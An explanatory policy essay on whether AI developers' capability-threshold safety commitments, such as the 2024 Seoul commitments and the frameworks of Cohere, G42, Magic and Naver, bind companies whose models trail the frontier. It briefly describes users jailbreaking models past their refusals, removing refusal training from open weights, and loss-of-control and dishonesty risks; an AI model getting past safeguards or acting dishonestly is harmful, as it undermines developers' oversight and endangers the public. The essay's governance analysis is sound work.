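# Whether capability-threshold commitments bind AI developers far behind the frontier

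## What did the developers promise, and what applies to models behind the frontier?

A capability-threshold commitment is a promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer to add safeguards, or to stop work, once one of its models reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, called the capability threshold. OpenAI's thresholds, for example, concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI's ability to improve itself. Developers usually set out their thresholds in a safety framework, a public policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and that twelve companies had one by December 2025.

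Capability-threshold commitments began among companies that build frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable in existence. Companies well behind them have since made the same kind of promise. A developer whose best model is clearly weaker than the leading models may never come near a danger threshold, and would then keep its promise without doing anything. Outsiders could learn little from its record about how it would behave under pressure. This concern applies only to duties that take effect when a dangerous model appears, and most of the duties developers accepted do not depend on that.

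### The if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped work out the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to prepare them.

Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons advice. Suppose a model could coach a malicious person as an expert adviser would, giving that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Karnofsky calls a capability like this a tripwire. Once a model has it, the developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting the advice. The developer must also store the model where terrorists would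 be highly unlikely to steal its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A developer that cannot do this should not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can.

These conditions are hard to meet. In 2024, users could "jailbreak" models, using certain patterns of dialogue to get past their refusals, and nobody knew how to prevent this reliably. Anyone who holds a model's weights can undo its refusal training altogether. Karnofsky considered it an advantage that the commitment would reduce risk "without affecting models lacking the tripwire capability". He also thought it could appeal to people who disagree about when, or whether, the capability will arrive. Those who think it is imminent would expect real safeguards soon, while those who think it is very distant or will never come could sign up expecting "little beyond running evaluations".

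So the slack is intentional, but the exception for evaluations matters because a developer cannot know that a model lacks a capability unless somebody tests for it. Careless testing can miss a capability that appears once someone prompts the model differently, fine-tunes it or gives it tools. Testing a weak model can take little effort. Karnofsky describes tests that set an easier task than the one of real concern, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does worse at these than a person working without advanced AI would probably be poor at advising on weapons. He also describes a buffer, under which the safeguards take effect when tests suggest that a model is getting close to the tripwire.

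Even the simplest if-then promise therefore requires someone to keep checking whether its condition holds. This checking is a standing duty, whatever the developer's models can do, while the duty to apply safeguards is triggered only once the condition is met.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to a set of voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, has the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The sixteen were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), xAI and Zhipu AI, a Beijing company now called Z.ai. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported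 that four more joined on 7 February 2025: the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

No official list separates frontier developers from the rest. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build the strongest models, and most observers would put twelve of the twenty signatories clearly behind them: Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection, Magic, MiniMax, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, TII, Z.ai and 01.AI. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI are harder to place. On any count, developers behind the frontier are a large share of the signatories, and probably the majority.

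Paragraph IV contains the most dramatic promise: in the extreme, signatories will not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. The other seven paragraphs mostly contain promises of a different kind.

| Paragraph | What the signatories promise | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Standing |
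| II | To set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them, check for breaches and monitor how close a model is to one | Standing |
| III | To explain how they will choose and apply safeguards that keep risk within the thresholds | Standing for the explanation, triggered for safeguards tied to a threshold |
| IV | To write down a process for models that reach a threshold, and to go further only if the remaining risk stays below it | Standing for the writing, triggered for the restraint |
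| V | To keep investing in their ability to carry out I to IV | Standing |
| VI | To adhere to I to V, and to assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Standing, except where it repeats a triggered duty |
| VII | To be open with the public about how they implement I to VI, and to share more detail with trusted actors such as governments | Standing, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets |
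| VIII | To explain how, if at all, outsiders help to assess the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it | Standing |

A developer with a harmless model can ignore the halt in paragraph IV, but paragraph II still applies. Signatories agree there to set thresholds with input from trusted actors, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. They also agree to keep "monitoring how close a model or system is to such a breach". To do that, a developer needs some estimate of its margin, the measured distance between what the model can do and the threshold, rather than just a yes or no. A company far behind the leaders may find that its margin is wide and easy to establish, but it still has to measure it, and outsiders can ask to see the results.

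The opening passage of the commitments contains more standing duties, which apply whether or not a model reaches a threshold. Signatories promise to demonstrate what they have done "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks", with the next AI summit, in France, as the deadline. They also affirm a list of current best practices, including red-teaming (having testers attack a model to find its weaknesses), protecting unreleased weights against insiders and hackers, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publicly reporting what a model can and cannot do.

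Standing duties can still be weak. A company satisfies paragraph VIII by explaining that it involves no outsiders. Paragraph I requires risk assessment during training only as "appropriate", and paragraph VII has exceptions wide enough for a reluctant company to avoid its requirements. The commitments also carry no penalty. But they require much more than stopping at a threshold that most of the signatories would not reach for years. If nothing else in the text limited these duties, a developer behind the frontier would owe most of them from the start.

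### Who counts as a frontier developer

The commitments end with a definition of frontier AI as very capable general-purpose models or systems that can do many kinds of work and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". All references to models or systems in the commitments "pertain to frontier AI models or systems only".

If "model" in paragraphs I to IV means "frontier model", a company without a frontier model has no risks to assess, no thresholds to set and no distance from those thresholds to monitor. Paragraphs V to VII would not apply to it either, since they concern how I to IV are carried out. In the opening passage, the signatories undertake to develop "their frontier AI models and systems" responsibly and to demonstrate how they have achieved this by publishing a framework, so a company that builds nothing at the frontier would have nothing to demonstrate.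 On this narrow reading, a developer behind the frontier owes almost nothing, apart perhaps from some research on the societal risks of frontier models, which it could carry out on other companies' products.

On a broader reading, a company that signed implied that its own best models fall under the commitments, and every signatory owed a published framework. The phrase "their frontier AI models" seems to presuppose that each signatory has some, or expects to. Otherwise, two governments announced an agreement that committed a dozen companies to nothing. The narrow reading also doesn't explain well why the promise to publish applies to "the above organisations", with no exception for the weaker ones, and has a deadline, the French summit. Signatories may change their approach to paragraphs I to VIII as the science develops, provided they explain the changes in public updates, but this allowance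 doesn't cover the promise to publish by the summit.

Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver, all signatories, acted as though they owed a framework and published one. Outside trackers also treated signatories as owing one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a running list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, with a separate heading for signatories that have "not yet published a safety framework", and it exempts no signatory for having weak models. METR has also drafted an illustrative "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI", so it is evidently possible to write one for weaker models. Zhang and colleagues go further and describe the companies without frameworks as having failed to honour their commitment.

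A company that markets itself or its products as "frontier" is badly placed to argue that the word does not apply to it. Mistral says in a policy paper on Europe's AI prospects that it has "built a frontier AI company in Europe". When it launched its Large 4 model in October 2026, it put the results under the heading "Frontier performance" and reported that the model ranked among the top five in the world on an independent index of cybersecurity skill. On one test in that index, which requires a model to reproduce a real software vulnerability and then patch it, Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model.

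The evidence from Mistral is weaker than it first looks, however. In its launch post, Mistral mostly compares Large 4 with other open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It says the model beats "even frontier closed models" at visual grounding (locating things in an image), which implies that Large 4 is generally behind the frontier. Mistral also explains that several leading closed models score near zero on the vulnerability test because they refuse to perform it, so their scores are little evidence of what they could do if they complied. And the Seoul definition doesn't specify how to treat a model that leads in one skill and trails in others. A company could argue with equal confidence that "the capabilities" means all of them or any of them. For a threshold on cyberattacks, presumably only the cyber capability should matter.

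Another problem with the definition is that it has no date. If "the most advanced models" means those of May 2024, the standard is fixed, and developers well behind the leaders have probably met it by late 2026. If it means the most advanced models at any given time, which is the more natural reading, the standard rises as the leaders advance. The commitments could then stop applying to a developer that fell behind, even if its own models kept getting more capable.

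A danger threshold, such as the ability to coach a novice through building a weapon, stays fixed as the frontier advances. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies, Anthropic's Mythos system had by mid-2026 found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, and written working exploits for them without human guidance. Once the leaders are that capable, a developer can trail them by a wide margin and still have a dangerous model. On the narrow reading, in which the bar moves with the frontier, the commitments would not cover that model. It is hard to believe that anyone intended this, though the wording permits it.

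The narrow reading also has a practical defect. A developer does not know for certain whether its next model will match the best ones until it has trained and tested it. If the duties begin only when a model reaches the frontier, they all begin at once, at a time the company may not have foreseen, and before it has set the thresholds that should have guided its decisions. Paragraph I, which provides for assessment before and during training, makes little sense on that timetable.

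Neither reading fits the whole text. The broad one cannot make "frontier AI models or systems only" mean "all models", so a company whose systems clearly trail the best can fairly argue that paragraphs I to IV do not cover them, but it has a much weaker case for publishing nothing. The better view is that every signatory owed a framework, and that a developer behind the frontier could have met this duty with a short one. It might explain why the company's current models fall outside the definition, how the company would notice if that changed, and what it would do then. Even a signatory that thought itself exempt could have published a page saying so.

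Promises need not have this gap. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, neither of which signed at Seoul, made domestic commitments in December 2024. Zhang and colleagues report that they pledged to assess safety "before models and services are made public". The pledge as quoted has no exemption for models below the frontier, so it applies to weaker developers too. It is vaguer than the Seoul text about catastrophic risk and has no equivalent of the halt.

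The newest international text does not settle whether developers behind the frontier are covered. Nine governments and nine companies signed it in Paris on 9 November 2026, according to the list in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork and, like them, addresses its main corporate duties to "developers of frontier models", but unlike them, it does not define the term. The signatories include Cohere, Mistral, Hugging Face, which is best known as a platform for sharing other people's models, and Synthesia, which makes AI video. Nearly all the duties apply continuously rather than only once a model reaches a threshold. Developers are to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have a means of shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. The declaration sets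 no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, so there is no common threshold for a weak model to stay below.

### Who published a framework

The deadline became 10 February 2025, the day the French summit opened. Shortly afterwards, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the original sixteen signatories and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of their commitments, which is a stricter test than publishing a framework. Meta and xAI were among the ten, although both appear on METR's list of companies with a framework.

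METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had frameworks by March 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories, and two were among the four that joined later. In December 2025 the number was still twelve. Companies on the list had revised their frameworks, but none of the other eight signatories had been added.

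| Signatory | Signed | Published instead of a framework | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | May 2024 | Nothing equivalent | June 2026, Future of Life Institute |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | May 2024 | Nothing equivalent | June 2026, Future of Life Institute |
| Inflection AI | May 2024 | Nothing equivalent | December 2025, METR |
| TII | May 2024 | Nothing equivalent | December 2025, METR |
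| IBM | May 2024 | A summary of its existing AI governance practices | December 2025, METR |
| Samsung Electronics | May 2024 | A safety framework for on-device AI | December 2025, METR |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | Nothing equivalent | December 2025, METR |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | Nothing equivalent | December 2025, METR |

The evidence on Mistral and Z.ai is fairly recent. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, recorded both companies as signatories without a published framework, and recommended that each publish one. The latest count for the other six is about a year old, and one of them may have published something since.

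The eight are not equally at fault. MiniMax and 01.AI signed three days before the summit, so nobody could reasonably have expected a serious framework from them by then. Their failure to publish one in the rest of 2025 is harder to excuse, since Magic and Nvidia joined on the same day and have both published. IBM and Samsung each produced a document, though METR does not count either as a framework for severe risks. That they published anything suggests they felt some obligation. Z.ai's chief executive signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and the company answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, which Mistral did not. Yet Z.ai had still not produced the framework it promised in 2024.

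All eight signatories that did not publish a framework are behind the frontier. Four of the twelve signatories in that group published one, as did all eight signatories outside it. The proportion depends on how the companies are sorted. If Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia were counted as behind the frontier, seven of the fifteen signatories in that group would have published, but all eight that did not would still be in it.

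The pattern has several possible explanations. Some of these companies may have adopted the narrow reading without saying so and concluded that they had no obligations. Smaller developers also have fewer people to write such documents, and journalists and watchdogs pay them less attention. Or they may have cared less. We can't tell from the publication record which of these explanations apply, and it would be unfair to infer from a missing document that a company does no safety work. Mistral, for example, said it was red-teaming Large 4 with cybersecurity firms, vetted partners and state authorities before releasing the weights, which is close to what paragraph I describes.

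Being far from a threshold protects a company only from breaking the duties that depend on the threshold. A developer with a harmless model cannot break a promise to withhold dangerous ones, but it can break a promise to publish a document by a certain day, and eight signatories missed that deadline. Unless one accepts the narrow reading in its strongest form, they broke their word on the part of the agreement that any outsider could check, when keeping it would have taken little more than some staff time. That is a bad sign for the more demanding part, but only a modest one, because a company may neglect paperwork it thinks pointless and still take a real danger seriously.

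The omission also weakens the triggered duty. Under paragraph IV, signatories promise to act when a model's risks reach "pre-defined thresholds", and a note adds that it should be possible to assess whether a breach has occurred. If a company has never published a threshold, outsiders cannot check whether its models have breached one, however capable the models become. Mistral planned to release the weights of Large 4 by the end of October 2026. If it still had no published framework by then, its customers and critics could compare the model's cyber scores with those of rival models, but not with any limit Mistral had set for itself. Setting a limit afterwards would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

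## What sets off the safeguards in these developers' own frameworks?

Four developers clearly behind the frontier have published safety frameworks: Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. A framework's trigger is the condition a model must meet before the developer has to act. METR compared the twelve published frameworks in December 2025 and found capability thresholds in all except Cohere's, Naver's and Nvidia's.

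So two of these four developers had no danger threshold. METR also noted which other elements each framework contains. In the table, "elicitation" means a tester's effort to bring out everything a model can do, using prompts, fine-tuning or tools.

| Element | Frameworks with it, out of 12 | Cohere | G42 | Magic | Naver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
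| Security for model weights | 11 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All twelve frameworks also contain some safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a process for updates. METR recorded whether each element is present, so a "yes" can mean the element is weak or heavily qualified. For instance, it counts xAI among the nine with capability thresholds, although the numerical limits it quotes from xAI concern behaviour, and a quite weak model could fail to meet either of them. An xAI model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a test of honesty under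 pressure.

Many of the frameworks contain two triggers. The first determines whether the developer must run demanding tests for dangerous capabilities. The second, the danger threshold, determines whether the test results require safeguards. If only models close to the frontier can meet the first condition, a weaker developer may never have to find out whether its model has crossed the danger threshold.

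### Danger thresholds

Amazon and Microsoft are hard to place relative to the frontier, but their frameworks contain good examples of thresholds that describe a danger in absolute terms. METR quotes the main clauses of both frameworks.

Amazon has three thresholds. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it can give a non-expert interactive, expert-level instruction that would let them reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It crosses the cyberattack threshold if someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of the field could use it to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. It crosses the third if it could replace human researchers altogether in building dangerous frontier models. Amazon tests its new frontier models during training and before release, and tries to find the upper limit of their capabilities. If a model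 crosses a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards against misuse and theft, tests the model again with them in place, and doesn't release it until the safeguards work.

Microsoft grades models as low, medium, high or critical risk in weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. On weapons, a model that gives an expert some help with a known threat is a medium risk. One that gives meaningful help to a person with an ordinary scientific education is a high risk. For a high-risk model, Microsoft must protect the weights against most cybercrime groups and add safeguards until the remaining risk is medium. If it can't, it has promised to pause development and deployment.

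A developer could not easily avoid such a duty by choosing an unusual threshold, at least in biology. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the biology thresholds in the published frameworks are mostly slight variations on one test. The Forum, an industry body, describes the test as whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources they have.

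A threshold like this can bind a developer behind the frontier. It doesn't refer to the strength of other developers' models, so a company two years behind the leaders would reach it about two years after them and would then have to apply the same safeguards. The choice of baseline can change this. Amazon measures a model's help against whatever research and tools the public already has, which may come to include strong rival models, so a later model could add too little to reach the threshold. OpenAI instead measures against the tools available in 2021.

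A weaker developer with a framework like Microsoft's would probably meet the autonomy threshold first. Under that threshold, a model is high risk if it can complete several days' worth of general human work by itself, or do the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert. Nearly all developers are trying to build a model that can do a week's work, unlike one that can advise on weapons.

The bigger obstacle is that some commitments cover only models at or near the frontier. Amazon's promise covers "frontier AI models developed by Amazon". Microsoft screens models with a "leading indicator assessment" during and after the main phase of training, before deployment, and at least every six months afterwards. Only a model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" goes on to the deeper assessment that gives it a grade. METR groups Microsoft, G42 and Magic as companies that had not yet trained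 and deployed frontier models and had promised intensive tests only for models approaching frontier performance. If Microsoft raises its standard for frontier capabilities each time the leaders advance, one of its models could become dangerous in absolute terms without ever being graded. A fixed standard will trigger the deeper assessment in time. The clauses METR quotes don't specify whether Microsoft's standard is fixed.

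The thresholds are also loosely worded. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds rested on words like "severe" with no measurable condition attached. "Material" help and "meaningful" uplift are similarly vague. A model far below the threshold would fall below it on any reading, so the vagueness mainly matters for models close to it, where the company that wants to release the model also decides what "meaningful" means.

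### Triggers tied to frontier status

Naver, a South Korean internet company, made frontier status part of the trigger for its safeguards. In its AI Safety Framework, Naver (2024) divided catastrophic risks into misuse, such as making biochemical weapons, and loss of control, which it defined as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". For loss of control, it sorted AI into three tiers that determined how often it would be evaluated. Naver would evaluate "frontier AI" every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. It would work out a cycle for "future AI" later, and it listed the cycle for "hyperscale AI" as "non-existent".

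Naver did not explicitly assign its own family of language models, HyperCLOVA X, to a tier, but towards the end of the document it calls the Korean-centred model it has built a "hyperscale sovereign language model". By its own description, its models belonged to the tier that needed no review. There are two reasons for a little caution. The official PDF is dated June 2024 but lists as its manager an AI Safety Center that Naver founded only in March 2026, so this copy is a later reissue and Naver may have altered the wording. The version that Naver (2024) posted on its website in August 2024 also has a general line about language models needing periodic reviews, so the company may have carried some out even though the schedule didn't require them.

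It is hard to see how the schedule could have started to apply while Naver trailed the leaders. Frontier AI, in Naver's definition, has the highest capabilities that exist now or will come in the next few years, which is if anything a higher bar than matching today's best model. The sixfold rule, for which Naver proposed to estimate performance from the computing power used in training, applied only within the frontier tier. Naver could therefore have trained a hyperscale model with six times the computing power of the last one, and then another with 36 times as much, without either requiring a review, as long as it kept calling them hyperscale.

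Stelling and colleagues gave Naver 90% for the frequency of its evaluations, a score that only Anthropic beat. They gave credit for a schedule based on both time and scale, which Naver had. They acknowledge that they score the presence of commitments, not their quality. Naver is an extreme case of this because its schedule apparently covered no model it had built.

The misuse half of Naver's 2024 framework did not have this gap, because it covered systems of every tier. Naver sorted them by whether they served a general or a special purpose and by how much they needed guardrails. It would release and monitor general-purpose systems with a low need, and withhold those with a high need until it had added protections. It would offer special-purpose systems with a low need only to authorised users. For special-purpose systems with a high need, the instruction was "Do not deploy AI systems". This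 could have stopped a weak model as well as a strong one, although the framework did not define the level of capability at which the need became high.

Naver (2026) replaced all this on 7 July 2026 with version 2.0, which concerns services more than models.

| | 2024 framework | Version 2.0, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Loss of control, and misuse such as biochemical weapons | Harm to life and safety, economic loss and unjust discrimination |
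| How Naver sorts systems | By technological tier for loss of control, by purpose and need for guardrails for misuse | By the service's field, its breadth of use and its likely impact |
| When Naver assesses them | Every three months or at a sixfold increase, for frontier AI only | Before launch for the riskiest services, with further evaluation after launch |
| Strictest outcome | Do not deploy | An impact assessment before launch, then continued evaluation |
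| Final decision | The board or its risk management committee | The board, through its risk management committee |

Naver kept the board's role, a matrix with four outcomes, and much of its concern with misuse, which it says it has refined into risks that arise within services. It dropped loss of control, the frontier tier, the fixed review cycle, the matrix cell that forbade deployment, and any mention of biochemical weapons. Naver attributes the redesign to its growing range of AI services, its use of several models together (some from other companies), and South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. These are sensible reasons to add rules about services, but they don't explain why a company should stop considering loss of control in the same document in which it announces shopping agents and says that AI services are starting to act autonomously.

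The new version binds Naver more than the old schedule did. Its rules apply to every AI service the company runs, including any it builds on another company's frontier model. A service in a high-risk field that is likely to have a large impact needs an assessment before launch, even if the model behind it isn't very capable. But Naver promises only to determine whether a service meets its safety standards, and doesn't say what happens if it fails. METR counted Naver's framework among nine with conditions for halting deployment because of a passage that version 2.0 leaves out, so by the same test the number would now probably be eight.

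Nvidia's framework also has a frontier trigger. In the clause METR quotes, Nvidia says it will at first limit access to a model's weights to essential staff when the model "shows capabilities of frontier AI models" before deployment. A company behind the frontier can't trigger this kind of condition, even if its models become dangerous, unless it misjudges its own position.

### A score on a public benchmark

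Magic, which builds AI for writing software, set its main trigger at 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a public test of programming problems. In the policy that METR quotes, Magic promised that if one of its models exceeded this score at the end of a training run, the company would add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned safeguards to its policy before developing the model much further or releasing it. If the evaluations were not ready by then, Magic would halt development until they were.

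Passing 50% obliges Magic to prepare tests that might show a need for safeguards, but doesn't directly trigger any. The danger thresholds come after that, and Magic describes them as illustrative. For cyberattacks, one sign is that the model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new vulnerabilities, or of breaking critical infrastructure, at least tenfold. Another is that the model would give a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. If a model passes one of Magic's red lines, the company may have to delay or pause development until it has contained the danger.

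A fixed score has a clear advantage over frontier status because it doesn't change as the frontier advances. Magic could fall further behind every year and still reach 50%. Outsiders can also understand the condition, and anyone with access to a Magic model could check it in an afternoon. Magic's second condition does depend on the frontier. Before Magic publicly deploys a model that exceeds the current frontier in coding, it will test the model for dangerous capabilities. A developer behind the frontier would never meet that condition, so its safeguards would depend almost entirely on the 50% rule.

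The benchmark's weakness is that it doesn't track all the dangers Magic lists. Skill at programming problems is a reasonable early sign of risk from cyberattacks and AI research, but a poor one for biological weapons, which Magic lists only as a potential concern. A model trained on a lot of biology but mediocre at programming could score under 50% and be more dangerous than one that scores above it. METR's template for weaker developers reduces this problem by setting limits on several benchmarks at once.

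The score also depends on how hard the tester tries. Suppose that a Magic model solves 46% of the problems when it gets one attempt at each, and 57% when it can run its code and correct its mistakes. Only the second score would require Magic to run a full set of evaluations. METR found no commitment to full elicitation in five frameworks, including Magic's, and the clause it quotes from Magic's specifies neither the method nor the set of problems, so a company that wanted to stay below the threshold could choose the method that gives the lower score.

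Little is publicly known about whether Magic's trigger has been met. In December 2025, METR still listed Magic among the companies that had not yet trained and deployed frontier models, and the policy it quoted still described the full evaluations as future work. Magic doesn't appear to have published a LiveCodeBench result for any model since it adopted the policy. Sequoia Capital, an investor in Magic, describes the company as "training frontier models" to build an AI software engineer, but that one-line summary isn't evidence of a score.

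That silence has several possible explanations. Perhaps no Magic model has passed 50%. Perhaps one has, and Magic has written the evaluations without publishing them, which would fall short of its promise to put them into the policy. Or perhaps a model passed 50% and Magic did nothing. Anyone could in principle check whether Magic kept its promise, but in practice they can't, because the promise does not require Magic to report the score.

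### Borrowed rule-outs

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, reduces the testing it has to do by relying on results from other developers' models. Its danger thresholds are conventional; one is whether a model could enable a person with only introductory experience of biology to develop a biological weapon. G42 starts with preliminary tests on public and in-house benchmarks. According to the passage that METR quotes, if a G42 model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that someone has found to be "definitively below the capability threshold", G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too.

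This is a sensible idea for a developer behind the frontier. A leading company may have spent months showing that its model can't help a novice make a weapon, and there seems little point in repeating the work on a model that knows less. But the presumption applies only up to the highest score of any outside model that someone has definitively ruled out. The following figures are invented and assume a single biology benchmark.

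| Model | Score | What its developer concluded | Consequence for G42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside model A | 60% | Definitively below the threshold | Sets the ceiling at 60% |
| Outside model B | 72% | Cannot rule the capability out | Cannot serve as a reference |
| Outside model C | 81% | Treats the model as over the threshold | Cannot serve as a reference |
| G42's first model | 55% | Scores lower than A | G42 may presume it is below |
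| G42's second model | 66% | Scores higher than A | G42 loses the presumption |

As long as leading developers can rule out the capability for each new model, the ceiling rises with the frontier, and a company that stays behind will always have a reference model above its own. Once the leaders can't rule it out, the ceiling stops at 60%. G42's second model trails the best outside model by 15 points but still can't use the shortcut. If G42's other preliminary tests can't rule out a hazardous capability either, the company must study the model in depth, this time with fine-tuning, tools and other forms of elicitation. So a developer well behind the frontier can set off this trigger, and this becomes more likely as the leading models become more dangerous.

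The leading developers had reached this point in biology by late 2025. OpenAI reported that it was treating GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model it released that December, as having high capability in biology "like other recent models". G42 could not safely use any of those models as a reference and would have to find an older or weaker one. In cybersecurity, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex had not reached its high level but expected its models to do so in the near future, so the model was hardly "definitively below" that level. Anthropic's Mythos, which discovered thousands of new vulnerabilities, has since made it even harder to find a strong reference model in this field.

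Even an outside model that tested below its developer's threshold may be the wrong reference for G42, whose own threshold may be lower. OpenAI's high level for cyberattacks includes automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets". G42's threshold covers powerful automated operations against "unsecured or secured targets" that could cause critical damage. A model could plausibly succeed against unsecured targets but fail against hardened ones. OpenAI would then correctly report that the model was below its threshold, but G42 would be wrong to conclude that the model was also below G42's. Relying on another developer's result is safer for biology, where the thresholds are similar.

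The models also need to be compared under equal conditions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) notes that relative assessments benefit from careful choice of benchmarks and standardised test settings. If model A scored 60% with search tools and several attempts, and G42's model scored 55% with a single attempt and no tools, G42's may be the stronger model. G42's commitment to elicitation would solve this problem if it covered the preliminary tests, but in the framework it seems to apply only to the later, deeper ones.

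The word "definitively" may also be too strong for any test result. OpenAI regards a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a frontier model can do, because prompting methods and tools keep improving. If so, a result from 2024 could be out of date by 2026 even if the model hasn't changed. G42's clause doesn't provide for a reference to expire.

If the deeper study finds that a model has reached a threshold, G42 applies one of four levels of protection for deployment and one of four for security. It must restrict deployment if it can't achieve the required deployment level, and pause development if it can't achieve the required security level. On paper this is the strongest of the four frameworks and the only one with every element in METR's comparison, perhaps because METR and SaferAI helped G42 write it. When G42 launched the framework in February 2025, it also promised annual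 external reviews and a transparency report, neither of which depends on any model's capability.

### Rules without a danger threshold

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, rejects danger thresholds. In its framework, Cohere says that other companies' thresholds address speculative risks from models reaching certain capabilities, and that the research is immature. It says studies of biological risk look at access to information but neglect the other steps leading to an attack, and don't systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet. Cohere concentrates instead on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". Its four worked examples are discriminatory results in hiring, insecure code, child sexual abuse material and malware.

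Cohere's trigger is its "bright line", under which a model is acceptable for launch when tests show no significant regressions from the versions already launched. If performance or security has got worse, staff investigate and fix the problem before deployment. The tests include a public benchmark for bias and exercises in which people try to make the model break its safety instructions. The chief scientist makes the final decision on the chief executive's authority.

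This rule applies at any level of capability, so it can delay a release even if Cohere is far behind the frontier. Each significant new version has to pass, so Cohere has to do some work to comply every time, and customers could learn something about its habits from a record of such launches. In that respect the rule is more demanding than Naver's schedule for frontier AI. It may also suit Cohere's business, because many customers run its models on their own systems, where Cohere can't see how they use them. The checks before launch are therefore the last ones it fully controls.

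Cohere's rule compares each model with an earlier one, not with a fixed level of risk. Suppose two successive versions each comply with 5 out of 100 requests for help with a serious crime, but the old version gives vague answers and the new one gives instructions that work. If the tests count refusals, Cohere will find no regression and can launch a more dangerous model. Greater knowledge of pathogens or software vulnerabilities would not count as a regression either. If the tests detected it at all, it would probably look like better performance.

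Small declines in safety may also add up without triggering Cohere's safeguards. Cohere gives no figure for what counts as a significant decline. If it treated a one-point drop on a safety test as insignificant and compared each version only with the one before, ten such drops in a row would leave its models ten points worse. However, Cohere refers to its previously launched "versions" in the plural, so it may compare each new version with several earlier ones.

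Cohere's complaint about the research was partly justified when Cohere (2025) announced the framework that February. But Anthropic was already running trials to measure how much access to a model helped novices with biological tasks, and OpenAI's threshold counts only help beyond what other tools could provide. The complaint is weaker now, at least for cyberattacks, because a model that finds thousands of real vulnerabilities poses a danger that is "observable today", in Cohere's own phrase. Cohere could add tests of offensive cyber skill, and a level at which it would stop, without abandoning its principle, but version 1.0 of its framework has no procedure for deciding that a speculative risk has become real.

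Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere 8%, the lowest score of the twelve companies, against a median of 18%. Their criteria concern catastrophic risk, which Cohere mostly sets aside, so a low score was almost inevitable and is little evidence of how well Cohere prevents the harms it does address. Naver has now moved closer to Cohere's approach with version 2.0 of its framework, which also applies to ordinary products immediately and sets no level of catastrophic capability that would stop a launch.

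### How far each trigger reaches

The last column of this table concerns a developer whose best model remains clearly weaker than the leaders'.

| Trigger | Condition | What the developer must then do | Reach behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger threshold (Amazon, Microsoft) | A model can give a defined kind of dangerous help or do a defined kind of work alone | Add safeguards, and hold the model back if they fail | Any sufficiently capable model in principle, but both companies reserve their full tests for frontier models |
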